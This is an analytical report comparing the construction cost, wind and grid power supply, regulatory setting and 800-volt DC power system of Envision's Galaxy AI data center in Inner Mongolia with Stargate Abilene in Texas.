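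Epoch AI's estimates of cost per GW depend heavily on which measure of power they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave a typical cost of $44 billion per GW of server power, chips included. Epoch AI now uses $38 billion per GW of IT power, which it takes to be 14% larger than server power. The change of measure accounts for nearly all of the drop, since 44 divided by 1.14 is 38.6. Per GW of facility power, Epoch AI's typical figure is $30 billion.

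Of the $38 million per MW, Epoch AI assigns $26 million to servers and networks and $12 million to construction, including land and the grid connection. It applies the same rate everywhere, including to Abilene and VNET, so only about $9.9 billion of its $31.2 billion figure for Abilene is for construction.

That is $5 billion less than the joint venture's budget. The gas-fired power plant beside the halls may account for part of the difference. In a separate model of a typical American site, Epoch AI assumes that all electricity comes from the grid and notes that generating power on site would probably raise the cost. The $15 billion may also include interest or a reserve for overruns.

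The $12 million has better support as a national average than the budget of one project. Epoch AI's model of a typical site takes its building costs from the 2025 index of Turner & Townsend, a construction consultancy. The model averages costs across the major American markets, adds 7–10% for liquid cooling, and counts land and substations separately.

According to Turner & Townsend's *Methodology*, the index uses costs from more than 300 live or recent projects in over 20 countries. It covers the shell, the fit-out, the mechanical and electrical equipment, and the contractor's margin and contingency. Its use here is limited because it describes conventional air-cooled data centers, whose cost per watt rose by 5.5% in the 2025 edition. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* warns that costs for AI sites vary widely and that extensive global benchmarks do not exist yet.

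A figure from Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, is closer to SemiAnalysis's implied $15 million. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a cost of up to $47 billion for 1 GW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, in 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each. The racks come to $32.4 billion, leaving about $14.6 million per MW for everything else. That remainder may include some network equipment as well as the building, so it is more of an upper limit on the building's cost.

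SemiAnalysis's implied figure of $15 million is therefore reasonable, though somewhat high for a typical American site. It is too low for Abilene, unless the joint venture spent much of its budget on the power plant.

### What Chinese data centers cost

ChinaTalk found a much smaller gap in early 2026. It estimated that construction cost $5.5–6.5 million per MW in China and $8–12 million in the United States. Using its averages of $6 million and $10 million, the Chinese cost was 60% of the American one. Even the low end of the Chinese range is 46% of the high end of the American range.

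Cutting the Chinese cost from $6 million to $3 million lowers ChinaTalk's ratio of Chinese to American cost from 0.6 to 0.3, and raising the American cost from $10 million to $15 million then lowers it to SemiAnalysis's 0.2. The Chinese cost explains more of the difference, and it is also where ChinaTalk differs most from other sources. ChinaTalk's American average is per MW of facility power and is equivalent to about $11 million per MW of IT capacity, close to Epoch AI's $12 million.

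The best evidence on what data centers cost to build in China comes from GDS, a large data center landlord listed in the US. In GDS's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), its chief financial officer, Daniel Newman, put the average cost of new projects at around RMB 20,000 per kilowatt, or $3 million per MW. At the exchange rate GDS used elsewhere on the call, RMB 20,000 per kilowatt is closer to $2.85 million per MW, so "below $3 million" would fit GDS's average new project as well as it fits Galaxy.

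GDS wants investors to think it builds efficiently. But it also used this cost to calculate the RMB 30–50 billion it told them it would invest over three years, so a figure much too low would soon lead to visible overspending. On its next call, GDS (2026) gave the same average for the capacity it was building. GDS says about half its bookings in the first half of 2026 came from newer markets, including Ulanqab and Horinger. The average should therefore be relevant to Galaxy's city.

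Falling prices do not explain why ChinaTalk's figure is twice as high. Newman said that like-for-like costs had fallen about 15% in three years, which implies that GDS was paying about $3.5 million per MW in 2023. ChinaTalk may have used averages that include smaller sites with more backup equipment, or it may have included costs that GDS does not count. It presents its estimate as rough and says that location and the amount of backup equipment make a large difference. GDS's figure is the better guide to the cost of a large new campus because GDS is spending its own money at that price.

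The estimates do not all count the same things:

| Estimate | Cost per MW | Power counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene joint venture | $12.5 million | Facility | Site budget, contents unpublished |
| Abilene joint venture | $18.2 million | IT | The same budget |
| Epoch AI's standard rate | $12 million | IT | Building, equipment, land, grid connection |
| Foxconn, without server racks | up to $14.6 million | Not stated | Everything except the racks |
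| ChinaTalk, United States | $8–12 million | Facility | Construction |
| ChinaTalk, China | $5.5–6.5 million | Facility | Construction |
| GDS, China | about $3 million | Not stated | Development of new sites |
| Galaxy, via Edison | below $3 million | Not stated | Construction |

An ordinary large Chinese data center costs about a quarter as much to build as an American one, based on figures from GDS for China and Epoch AI for the United States. Galaxy is at most slightly cheaper than an ordinary Chinese data center.

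The match with GDS also suggests that Envision's figure leaves out the wind farms, which probably have a separate budget, as the batteries may too. If the same $3 million had also paid for 420 MW of wind turbines and a dedicated power line, Envision's halls would have to be far cheaper than those of an experienced landlord. If Abilene's $15 billion does include its gas plant, a comparison between the two campuses includes the cost of power generation only for the American one.

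### Why building in China is so cheap

Plentiful labor is one of the better-documented causes. Tan and colleagues cite a local report of nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data center projects in the zone around Galaxy. SemiAnalysis' *The Wild Wild West of Lego Datacenters* reports that Crusoe raised wages by 30% to attract workers to Abilene, Texas, and needed more than 9,000 of them at the peak. None of these sources compares builders' wages in the two countries, but ChinaTalk puts the pay of a data center operator at about $22,000 a year in China and over $120,000 in the United States. If the gap is similar for electricians and welders, their labor costs about a fifth as much in China.

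Even so, cheap labor can't account for most of the difference. Newman said that mechanical and electrical equipment makes up about 70% of GDS's development cost. If the American $15 million divides the same way, $10.5 million goes to equipment and $4.5 million to everything else. An American developer who got the labor, concrete and steel for free would still spend three and a half times GDS's total cost. Labor would explain somewhat more of the difference if the 70% includes installation.

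Most of the saving must therefore come from the equipment. Either Chinese developers pay less for each transformer, generator and cooling unit, or they install fewer.

Prices in China have been falling. William Huang, who founded and runs GDS, told analysts that very large orders had made suppliers willing to charge less. American developers are in a weaker position because of turbine shortages, which Tom's Hardware reports have pushed some deliveries to 2030. But this doesn't show how far apart Chinese and American prices are. A comparison of the same transformer's price in each country would help, but none of the published estimates includes one.

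There is direct evidence that Galaxy installs less equipment, at least for cooling. It has no central chiller plant, while Epoch AI identified rows of chillers beside the buildings in aerial images of Abilene. Envision has not published how much money this saved. The design is common in Inner Mongolia, so it could help explain low costs across the region, but not why Envision's would be lower than those of other data centers there.

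AI data centers can also be simpler than older ones. Huang said changes in their architecture were another reason for GDS's falling costs. Analysys Mason's *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (2026) describes how neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI computing, reuse one standard design at sites with cheap energy instead of engineering each building separately.

If an American developer could cut $12 million per MW to $6 million in this way, a similar building would cost half as much in China as in America. But Abilene is evidence that such a saving is not easy. Crusoe put up eight buildings of equal capacity there, on a site it chose partly for cheap wind power, and the project was still expensive. The rush to build, a shortage of workers and the power plant may have offset whatever Crusoe saved through repetition.

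Prefabrication seems to contribute less. Caixin Global reports that a modular AI data center in Ulanqab can be ready in 100 days and that modular construction cuts overall costs by more than 10%. Tan and colleagues say that Chinese developers rarely build in a fully modular way because they have so many workers, and that construction costs keep falling anyway.

Envision's integration may have saved time or made electricity cheaper, but no published figures show that it made construction cheaper. GDS relies on outside suppliers and builds for about the same cost. Unless Galaxy's $3 million covers considerably more equipment than GDS's does, integration did little to lower the cost of the halls.

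The price competition that Everlyn and colleagues describe and the thin returns on Chinese projects mostly affect rents. A landlord who accepts a low return charges less rent but still pays the same for the building. Competition lowers construction costs only when contractors and equipment makers also accept low margins. Huang's remarks about suppliers suggest that some do, though he was describing the benefits of scale.

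Returns may also not be thin for everyone. GDS expects its new sites to earn an annual gross profit of 10–11% of their cost and, with about 60% of the money borrowed, a return on equity of around 20%. Newman called the yield reasonable. Low construction costs let Chinese landlords charge low rents and still make money. To earn 10.5%, a landlord needs a gross profit of about $315,000 a year from a megawatt that cost $3 million to build, and nearly $1.6 million from one that cost $15 million.

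Envision could also make Galaxy look cheaper by setting low transfer prices, which are the prices one part of a company charges another. If its battery affiliate supplied the campus at cost, the campus's recorded cost would be lower by the profit the affiliate gave up. The company has a motive, because Galaxy is an advertisement for Envision's products, but its internal prices are not public.

The effect would be modest in any case. Envision did not make all of Galaxy's power and cooling plant. If it had, and had charged 20% below the market price, the plant would have cost about $2.6 million per MW at market prices instead of $2.1 million. That would raise the total to about $3.5 million per MW, still less than a quarter of $15 million.

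### How much the saving matters once the servers are in

By SemiAnalysis's figures, Envision saves $12 million per MW, or $9.6 billion over 800 MW. That is about 31% of the $31.2 billion that Epoch AI estimates Abilene cost, including its chips.

This calculation mixes two sets of assumptions, though. Epoch AI's total includes only $9.9 billion for construction, so subtracting $9.6 billion would leave just $0.3 billion to build the campus. A more consistent method is to add each estimate of American construction costs to the same $26 million per MW for servers and networks. The table does this for 800 MW and assumes that Galaxy cost $3 million per MW to build.

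| American construction cost per MW | Galaxy's construction cost as a share of it | Saving over 800 MW | American campus with servers | Saving as a share of that campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million (Epoch AI) | 25% | $7.2 billion | $30.4 billion | 24% |
| $15 million (implied by SemiAnalysis) | 20% | $9.6 billion | $32.8 billion | 29% |
| $18.2 million (Abilene joint venture) | 16% | $12.2 billion | $35.4 billion | 34% |

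If SemiAnalysis is right and the servers cost the same in both countries, a fully equipped Galaxy would cost about 71% as much as its American equivalent, not 20%. In practice, server costs will differ because Chinese and American chips differ in price and efficiency. The saving on the building also matters less when servers are more expensive. $12 million is about a quarter of Foxconn's $47 million per MW.

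Local figures also suggest that building work is a small part of the total. *Token与土豆齐飞，乌兰察布藏不住了* (沈, 2026) puts GPUs and other core components at 40–50% of investment in Ulanqab's computing centers, and land, building work and electricity, the part that mostly stays in the local economy, at only 10–15%. These categories don't match Epoch AI's and leave a large remainder, which presumably includes power and cooling equipment brought in from elsewhere.

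The saving is smaller still as a share of annual costs, because a building outlasts several generations of servers. Epoch AI's model of a typical American site spreads upfront spending over the life of each asset and adds the cost of capital. The resulting annual cost is about 24% of the purchase price for servers and 13% for the building. At 13%, saving $12 million per MW on construction reduces annual costs by about $1.6 million per MW. The model's total annual cost is $8.5 million per MW, or about $8.9 million if construction costs $15 million per MW instead of the model's $12 million. Building at a fifth of the American price would therefore reduce the yearly cost of owning and running the data center by about 18%.

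## Where the electricity comes from

Over a full year, Envision's wind farms can probably supply somewhat more than half of the electricity for Galaxy's first two phases. The public grid has to supply the rest, and nearly everything during a long calm. Envision could meet its target of over 60%, but only if little wind power is wasted. If its claim of more than 80% refers to the full 800 MW campus, meeting it would take four or five times the capacity of the two known wind farms.

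### From the turbines to the halls

According to Tom's Hardware, the first two phases are to draw on two wind farms with a combined maximum output of 420 MW. Envision's dedicated line carries the power to the campus. The plans in the substation report include three 220-kilovolt lines. One runs to a step-up station, which raises the voltage of renewable power for transmission. The other two run to the Baiwan switching station, a junction for high-voltage lines.

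Baiwan is almost certainly part of the public grid, though the report doesn't name its owner. A campus running only on its own wind power would not need Baiwan. Only the grid side has a spare line, which also suggests that the designers saw the grid as the supply that must not fail.

The two farms are about 80 km apart, a distance Edison says is meant to reduce the chance of low wind at both. A weather front moving at 40 km/h takes two hours to travel that far, so one farm can still be running when the other slows down. If the two farms are equally variable and their outputs have a correlation of ρ, the swings in their combined output are √((1+ρ)/2) times those of a single farm of the same total size. The swings would be 5% smaller with a correlation of 0.8 and 13% smaller with a correlation of 0.5. The distance doesn't raise average output, and it helps little when the whole region is calm.

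### How much of the load the wind can cover

A wind farm's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum. Edison puts it at roughly 35–40% in Inner Mongolia, so 420 MW of turbines would average 147–168 MW. That is 61–70% of the 240 MW load expected from phases one and two. Envision's target of over 60% presumably comes from a similar calculation.

The result depends on what the 240 MW includes. Phase one has 120 MW of IT capacity, so 240 MW is probably the IT capacity of two equal phases, excluding cooling and conversion losses. The two phases would need about 267 MW in total at ChinaTalk's ratio of IT capacity to facility power. The table compares the same two wind farms with that load and with larger versions of the campus.

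| Load | Average power needed | Wind's share at 35% capacity factor | Wind's share at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phases one and two, as stated | 240 MW | 61% | 70% |
| Phases one and two, with cooling and losses added | 267 MW | 55% | 63% |
| Whole project in the substation report | 480 MW | 31% | 35% |
| Full campus of 800 MW IT capacity, with cooling and losses | 890 MW | 17% | 19% |

All these shares assume that the halls run at full load and that no wind power goes to waste. An annual average doesn't show how poorly wind output can match demand from hour to hour. At full power the farms produce 180 MW more than a 240 MW load can use, and on a calm day they produce almost nothing.

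Without batteries, wind at a 37.5% capacity factor would meet between 37.5% and 66% of the campus's demand. The 420 MW of turbines would average 157.5 MW, which would cover 66% of a 240 MW load if the campus could use all of it. The share would fall to 37.5% in the extreme case where the turbines ran at full power for 37.5% of the year and stood still for the rest, because the campus could use only 240 of the 420 MW while they ran. Real wind has many hours of intermediate output, so the true share lies between these limits.

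To get 60% of 240 MW from wind, Galaxy has to use an average of 144 MW of wind power. Galaxy can waste at most 2% of the wind farms' output if their capacity factor is 35%, or about 14% if it is 40%. Cooling and losses raise the target to 160 MW, which the farms can produce only if their capacity factor is above 38%.

A shortage of chips could let Envision meet its target by leaving some of its tenants' racks empty. If the first two phases drew only 80% of the 240 MW, the farms could in principle supply 77–88% of the electricity used, though more of their output would be wasted in windy hours.

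### What a four-hour battery can and cannot cover

Envision is adding batteries that can deliver their rated power for four hours. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Edison gives their power rating, and Envision mentioned only "large-scale energy storage" at the launch. If the batteries were rated at 240 MW, which is a generous assumption, they would hold 960 megawatt-hours (MWh).

Such a battery could run the first two phases for four hours without wind. The farms' 180 MW surplus at full power would recharge it in a little over five hours, ignoring losses. It could store power from a windy night for use on a calm morning, which would reduce the amount of wind power wasted.

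Over a full day without wind, the two phases would use 5,760 MWh, six times what the battery holds. Over three such days they would use about 17,300 MWh, more than all the storage in Ulanqab, which Lu puts at 11,100 MWh. The batteries also smooth sudden changes in the load, according to Tan and colleagues, but that takes far less stored energy than covering a windless day.

The grid connection therefore has to be large enough for the entire load, even if the grid supplies only 40% of the electricity over a year.

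### What the grid burns

Inner Mongolia had 117 GW of wind capacity in June and has about 130 GW of fossil-fuel plants, most of which burn coal, according to Világgazdaság, citing the Financial Times. Comparing capacities overstates wind's contribution. At a capacity factor of 35–40%, the turbines would average 41–47 GW, while the coal plants can run on demand.

Ulanqab has over 20.3 GW of renewable capacity, more than most places. That is two-thirds of its total, so other plants must make up about 10 GW. The Inner Mongolia Department of Ecology and Environment's *关于内蒙古能源集团乌兰察布1×60万千瓦煤电扩建项目环境影响报告书的批复* (2026) gives environmental approval for a new 600 MW coal unit beside two existing 300 MW units in Fengzhen, which is part of Ulanqab.

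Galaxy will use the most grid electricity in calm weather, when many of the region's other wind farms are also producing little. The share of coal power in its grid electricity will therefore probably be higher than the region's annual average.

Data centers and related internet services in Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global. That is an average of about 920 MW. At full load, the complete 800 MW campus would need about 890 MW, nearly as much as that citywide average.

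### The claims of 80% and 100%

At the launch in August, Envision said more than 80% of the campus's electricity comes directly from renewable sources, as Sajid (2026) reported for the Turkish news agency Anadolu. The target of over 60% covers only phases one and two and the two known wind farms, so both figures could be right.

For the full campus, 80% would mean an average of about 710 MW. At the local capacity factor, that takes 1.8 to 2 GW of wind turbines, even if no output is wasted. Lu reports that 2 GW of renewable capacity backs the data center, so the 80% claim makes sense as a plan. It might also be true of phase one alone, which needs only about 133 MW with cooling, if both wind farms were already running, but 420 MW of turbines can't supply that share of an 800 MW load.

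Some reports claimed more than Envision did. OneStop ESG's *Envision's 2GW AI Data Centre in China Runs Entirely on Renewables* describes a campus with its own generation and storage in place of a conventional grid connection, which the two lines to Baiwan contradict. Gerke's *China setzt auf grüne KI-Infrastruktur* attributes to SemiAnalysis the milder claim that the site will be largely independent of the public grid. That is hard to reconcile with a target that leaves up to 40% of the electricity to the grid. Envision's launch statement probably contributed to the confusion by calling the campus "powered directly by renewable energy" without giving a percentage.

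A high share of green electricity isn't unusual in Ulanqab. Alibaba Cloud told Caixin Global that green power accounts for 90% of its data center's consumption there. Companies can reach such shares by buying green power through the grid, so the dedicated line would be what distinguishes Galaxy.

### The rules on direct connection

China calls this arrangement green power direct connection. A wind or solar plant sends electricity to a user over a dedicated line without first feeding it into the public grid. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, and the National Energy Administration issued the national rules in May 2025 as Notice No. 650. The user may keep a grid connection or do without one.

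A project with a grid connection has to meet two minimums:

- It must use at least 60% of the electricity its wind or solar plants could generate.
- That electricity must cover at least 30% of its consumption, rising to 35% by 2030.

Envision's target of over 60% is a share of consumption, so it should be compared with the 30% minimum, which it would exceed twofold.

National rules generally allow a project to sell up to 20% of its output to the grid in places with a continuously running spot market. Inner Mongolia's rules, which the regional energy bureau explained in January 2026, forbid such sales except by certain hydrogen-based fuel projects. If Galaxy falls under these rules, Envision has to store its surplus wind power or lose it, which makes the 60% target harder to reach.

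The minimums may also explain the size of the wind farms. Their 420 MW would supply 31–35% of the electricity for the 480 MW project in the substation report, almost exactly the minimums for now and for 2030. This could be a coincidence, or Envision may have sized the farms so that the whole 480 MW would qualify for direct connection. If so, the 60% share applies when only half of that load is running, and it would fall as the campus grew unless Envision added turbines.

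Galaxy's data halls may have opened before its wind turbines started running, so a finished hall doesn't prove that either wind farm is working. National rules call for a wind farm and the data center it supplies to start up together, but Inner Mongolia's officials approve the wind farm only after construction of the data center has begun and money has been spent on it. If the turbines are late, the owner can arrange temporary supply with the grid company.

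In Inner Mongolia, a wind farm and a data center with different owners need a supply contract of at least ten years that sets ranges for volume and price. A single owner, such as Envision, can run both as one business and skip that negotiation. It still pays grid fees, system costs and government surcharges, which local officials may not waive, but Világgazdaság reports that direct connection can avoid part of the transmission cost.

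Notice No. 650 covers lines to a single user, but Galaxy has two tenants. Envision might count as the single user because it owns the halls. If not, the campus could use the newer multi-user arrangement, in which several customers share one line, as described in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026). Shanghai's work plan cites a 2026 notice, No. 688, as the national basis for this arrangement. The multi-user rules that gmt8press summarises have the same 60%, 30% and 35% thresholds.

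NDRC's *关于2025年可再生能源电力消纳责任权重及有关事项的通知* (2025) introduced a separate policy on green-power shares for new data centers at the national computing hubs, regardless of which line delivers the power. Officials measure these shares mainly through green certificates, which are tradable proof of renewable generation. In 2025 they monitored the shares but did not enforce them.

Inner Mongolia requires a green-power share of at least 80% for new data centers in the Horinger cluster, the region's part of the national programme. Operators can meet this requirement through direct connection, green-power trading or certificates, so a data center can comply while its servers run on coal power. It is unclear whether Galaxy's plot is inside the cluster. If it is, Envision's "more than 80%" is roughly what every new data center there has to achieve.

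The Zhongjin Data computing base, also in Ulanqab, had a direct connection before Galaxy did. Its system began operating in July 2025 and was the first in China, according to SMM's *The first direct connection project of green electricity for data centers* (2025).

### The off-grid system in Chifeng

Envision's 2 GW system in Chifeng has no connection to a larger grid and no synchronous generators, the heavy spinning machines that steady the frequency in an ordinary power system. Tan and colleagues report that power electronics alone keep the frequency steady. This is technically harder than anything in Galaxy's supply, because no outside source can correct an imbalance.

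The system works partly because its main customer, the Chifeng ammonia plant, can use less power when supply falls. The plant adjusts its production in real time to the wind and sun, according to an account by Zhang Jian, Envision's chief hydrogen engineer, carried by Peking University. Envision says its pilot data center there is the first AI data center to run entirely on direct green power. That is believable for a small load on a 2 GW system, since the ammonia plant can cut back first when the wind drops.

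At Galaxy the data center is the main load. Its tenants could in principle pause AI training when the wind drops, but the idle servers would cost far more than the electricity saved. By Epoch AI's figures, owning servers and networks costs about $6.2 million per MW a year, roughly 13 times the cost of supplying a megawatt of electricity for a year in Inner Mongolia. Chifeng is good evidence that Envision can manage variable power, but it only weakly suggests that Galaxy could run without the grid.

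### Abilene's gas turbines

Stargate Abilene also combines a grid connection with its own generation, but burns gas on site. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, Crusoe finished 360 MW of gas turbines there in January 2026, after 13 months of work. Crusoe says the site draws mainly on the Texas grid and its growing supply of renewable power. Cleanview thinks the turbines may be a primary power source at first and become backup once the full grid connection is ready.

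The gas plant may grow much larger. Crusoe has ordered 29 turbines from GE Vernova, totaling nearly 1 GW. Together with 180 MW of turbines from another manufacturer, they would roughly match Abilene's planned 1.2 GW of facility power. Crusoe has not said where all of them will go.

Abilene's gas plant has less capacity than Galaxy's wind farms (360 MW versus 420 MW), but it can run at full power on a still night. If Crusoe ran it constantly, it could produce more than twice as much electricity over a year. Unlike wind turbines, it needs fuel and emits carbon dioxide. Gas can also let a developer start before the grid is ready. Because Envision's wind farms can't do this, its approach suits a region whose grid already has spare power.

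### What the electricity costs

SemiAnalysis estimates the all-in price of electricity in Inner Mongolia at about $0.055 per kWh, according to Edison. A one-megawatt load running all year uses 8.76 million kWh, which would cost about $480,000 at that price.

Other reported electricity prices for Ulanqab are similar. Caixin Global gives 0.30–0.35 yuan per kWh, or 4.4–5.2 cents at the exchange rate it uses, and Világgazdaság gives 0.358 yuan, or 5.3 cents. The industrial price in Beijing is about 0.80 yuan, so the same megawatt would cost just over $1 million a year there. Caixin Global's claim that Ulanqab's prices can save a 1 GW data center 5 billion yuan a year is on the high side, because it implies a saving of 0.57 yuan per kWh, more than the full price gap with Beijing. Világgazdaság also reports that data centers using Chinese chips can get cheaper power, so a tenant's choice of chips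 may affect its bill.

Abilene's electricity cost is harder to estimate because it depends on the Texas grid and the price of gas. Each cent of difference per kWh comes to $87,600 per MW a year. Even if electricity cost twice as much at Abilene as at Galaxy, the gap would be about $480,000 per MW a year, less than a third of the $1.6 million that cheap construction saves by SemiAnalysis's figures. The real gap is probably smaller, since cheap wind power was one of Crusoe's reasons for choosing Abilene.

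Other landlords in Ulanqab get cheap grid power without owning wind farms, so Envision's wind farms lower its costs only by as much as their power is cheaper than the grid's. If that difference were one cent per kWh and wind supplied 60% of the load, Envision would save about $53,000 a year per MW of load.

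## Power conversion and cooling inside the halls

Galaxy's 800-volt direct-current system is ahead of normal American practice, but the only hall known to use it has a capacity of 5 MW, or 0.6% of the campus's planned total. Envision's claim that the system is a world first is true only if the system is defined narrowly. The cooling design, which has no central chiller plant, affects much more of the campus, but data centers in northern China have been cooled this way for years.

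### From the substation to the chip

Power reaches a data center at thousands of volts as alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second. Chips run on direct current (DC), which flows one way, at less than one volt. Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes the usual steps in between:

1. A transformer lowers the supply from, for example, 35,000 volts to 415.
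2. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps the servers running if the supply fails. It typically turns the AC into DC, the form in which batteries store and release power, and then back into AC.
3. Distribution units and heavy conductors carry the 415-volt AC to the racks.
4. Power supplies in each rack rectify it, meaning that they turn AC into DC, at 54 volts.
5. Further converters near the chips lower the voltage to the level they need.

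Every conversion loses some energy as heat. *Inside the 800VDC Revolution*, another SemiAnalysis report (Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang, 2026), counts seven stages and calculates that only 82% of the electricity gets through all of them. The last converters before the chip lose 8% of what they receive, and the rack power supplies lose 6%. The UPS lowers overall efficiency by about three percentage points.

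In Galaxy's 5 MW hall, solid-state transformers convert 10,000-volt AC directly to 800-volt DC. Tan and colleagues report that this removes the low-voltage transformers, the UPS and the rectifiers. *Envision unveils energy systems for AI data centres* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that each of Envision's units handles 2.5 MW, so the hall needs at least two.

An ordinary transformer works at the grid's frequency of 50 or 60 cycles a second, which requires a massive iron core. A solid-state transformer (SST) first uses semiconductor switches to turn the incoming AC into DC. It then converts the DC to AC at 20,000 cycles a second or more, passes that through a small transformer, and converts the output back to DC. According to Bontigui and colleagues, the higher frequency lets the core shrink by about 90%. An SST does all these conversions in one compact device.

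The servers' chips cannot use 800 volts directly, so the hall also has equipment that adjusts the DC voltage. Every design that Bontigui and colleagues model still has an 8% loss in the final converters. They estimate that a complete SST system is 87.4% efficient, about five percentage points better than the conventional chain.

### Why 800 volts

Electrical power is voltage times current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. A rack that draws 600 kW needs about 11,100 amperes at 54 volts:

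600,000 W ÷ 54 V ≈ 11,100 A

A 600 kW load needs 750 amperes at 800 volts. The heat lost in a conductor equals its resistance times the square of the current, so the same conductor would lose about 219 times as much at 54 volts as at 800. In practice, builders use a thinner conductor at 800 volts, which saves copper and space but gives up part of the reduction in heat loss. At around 50 volts, a 1 MW rack would need roughly 200 kg of copper bars.

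The factor of 219 overstates a data center's gain because conventional sites use 54 volts only inside the rack. They carry power through the hall at 415 volts AC, and Nvidia expects 800-volt DC to need 45% less copper than 415-volt AC.

Racks of 600 kW are also not yet available. Nvidia's current Vera Rubin racks draw at most 180–220 kW, which Bontigui and colleagues say conventional AC can still supply. Unless Galaxy's tenants have installed far denser racks, the 5 MW hall does not yet need 800 volts. Using 800 volts can save some energy and floor space now, and it gives Envision experience with the system before denser racks require it.

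### Absorbing sudden changes in load

Training a large AI model involves thousands of chips that calculate in unison and then pause to exchange data. According to Nvidia, a rack's power draw can jump from about 30% to 100% and back within milliseconds. If every rack in the 5 MW hall did this at once, the load would change by 3.5 MW. Across 800 MW, it would change by 560 MW, about the output of a large coal unit, and far too fast for a power station to match.

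Envision manages these swings with its Dubhe Controller, which coordinates the transformers and the batteries. The load of the hall always equals the power from the SSTs plus the power from the batteries. When the chips speed up, the batteries can therefore supply the difference while the SSTs raise their draw from the grid gradually. When the chips pause, the batteries can absorb the surplus. Envision describes this on three timescales:

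- **Milliseconds:** the controller adjusts the SSTs and batteries together, so that the swing stays inside the hall.
- **Seconds:** the batteries add power while the rest of the supply catches up.
- **Minutes:** the batteries keep the hall running if the supply fails, which is the job of the UPS in a conventional hall.

Smoothing the fast swings in load requires a quick response but little energy. Supplying 3.5 MW for ten seconds takes about 10 kWh, while running the whole hall for ten minutes takes more than 830 kWh. Nvidia recommends capacitors close to the racks for the fastest changes and batteries for the slower ones. Envision mentions only batteries in its statement, although power converters normally contain their own capacitors. The company sells a sodium-ion battery for smoothing load swings and a lithium one for longer backup, but it doesn't say in the statement which type Galaxy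 uses.

An AI system that Envision calls the Dubhe Energy Foundation Model supports the controller. A large model is unlikely to react within milliseconds, so this one more likely forecasts supply and demand while simpler control circuits handle sudden changes. Udinmwen reports that trials of the controller and the model began in August 2026, about three months before Envision announced the system.

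### Whether it is a world first

On 2 November 2026, Envision announced the "world's first commercial deployment" of an integrated 800-volt DC power system in a large-scale AI data center. Several earlier installations nearly fit that description.

The strongest rival to Envision's claim to be first is a system that the Taiwanese equipment maker Delta installed at a campus in north China for Meituan, a food-delivery and services company. Delta (2026) also described it as a global first, nine months before Envision's announcement. Its SSTs convert medium-voltage AC to DC at 240, 400 or 800 volts. Delta doesn't specify how much of Meituan's load runs at 800 volts, and it describes batteries as optional. Envision could therefore still be the first to run SSTs, 800-volt distribution and batteries together.

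The other precedents are partial. Vision's *800V HVDC Delployed* (2026), a battery maker's account of its own project, describes 800-volt storage and backup at another AI data center in Inner Mongolia, but no SST. Bontigui and colleagues cite Chinese trade reports that China XD Electric had already deployed 2.4 MW SSTs in data centers under the national computing programme. Envision's system was running by June at its pilot data center in Chifeng, a project with the internet company Tencent, but Envision may not count a pilot as commercial.

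Envision was therefore almost certainly not the first to put an SST in a data center, and probably not the first to use 800 volts. Its claim to be first depends on the words "integrated" and "commercial". "Large-scale" describes the campus better than the 5 MW hall. Envision may have extended the system before November, but its announcement doesn't include a capacity figure.

### The efficiency and copper figures

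In June 2026, Envision claimed a conversion efficiency of up to 98.5% and a copper saving of up to 80%. OhmyNews later repeated both figures in its account of Ulanqab. The figures were more modest by November, when *КПД превысил 98% при мощности 3 ГВт* gave an efficiency above 98%, against 94–95% for conventional systems, and a copper saving of 45–60%. The lower end of that range matches Nvidia's estimate. EconoTimes notes that these are all company figures, unsupported by measured results.

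An efficiency of 98% is believable. Researchers at ETH Zurich reached it with a 400 kW prototype that converted 13,200-volt AC to 800-volt DC, and Johann Kolar regards 98–98.5% as the state of the art for full-scale units. But "up to 98.5%" refers to a converter's best operating point. Efficiency varies with load, and the load from AI servers changes constantly, so the average at Galaxy could be lower.

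The 98% also covers only the path from medium-voltage AC to the 800-volt supply. It cannot be compared with the 82% that Bontigui and colleagues calculate for the whole conventional chain, which includes the converters beside the chips.

ETH Zurich researchers found that an ordinary transformer combined with a modern silicon-carbide rectifier can match the efficiency and functions of an SST. If that holds in large data centers, most of the energy saving comes from removing conversion stages and distributing DC, and operators could achieve it with older, better-understood equipment. The SST would still save space. Bontigui and colleagues expect the first SSTs to cost more than the equipment they replace, so the 5 MW hall is unlikely to explain Galaxy's low construction cost.

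The reliability of SSTs is harder to judge than their efficiency. Conventional transformers last 30 to 40 years. As of May 2026, no SST maker had published reliability data from use at data center scale, and the longest-running installation they could cite, on the Swiss railways, had operated since 2011. *Sequential Operating Simulation of Solid State Transformer-Driven Next-Generation 800 VDC Data Center* (2026), which models the same conversion from 10,000 volts to 800, also notes that long tests with realistic loads remain scarce. *Advancing Power Distribution in Data Centers Through Solid-State Transformer (SST) Technology*, a slide presentation on a university design, warns that maintaining SSTs requires power-electronics specialists instead of transformer technicians.

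### China's head start with direct current

Chinese data centers have used DC for almost two decades. The state carrier China Telecom began pilots at 240 volts in 2007, and Alibaba introduced a DC power system called Panama in 2018. Tan and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the Chinese data centers built in the past decade run on DC, while about 97% of American ones still use an AC UPS. Chinese operators and suppliers therefore had less to change. Delta's SST can supply 240 volts as well as 800, so it can also serve older DC equipment.

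The higher voltage still brings new hazards. When a switch opens under load, current can jump the gap as an arc of extremely hot gas. AC helps the arc go out because it drops to zero 100 to 120 times a second, but DC doesn't, so the hall needs breakers designed for DC. Technicians may also need insulated gloves and a face shield at 800 volts for tasks they could do with little protection at 48 volts.

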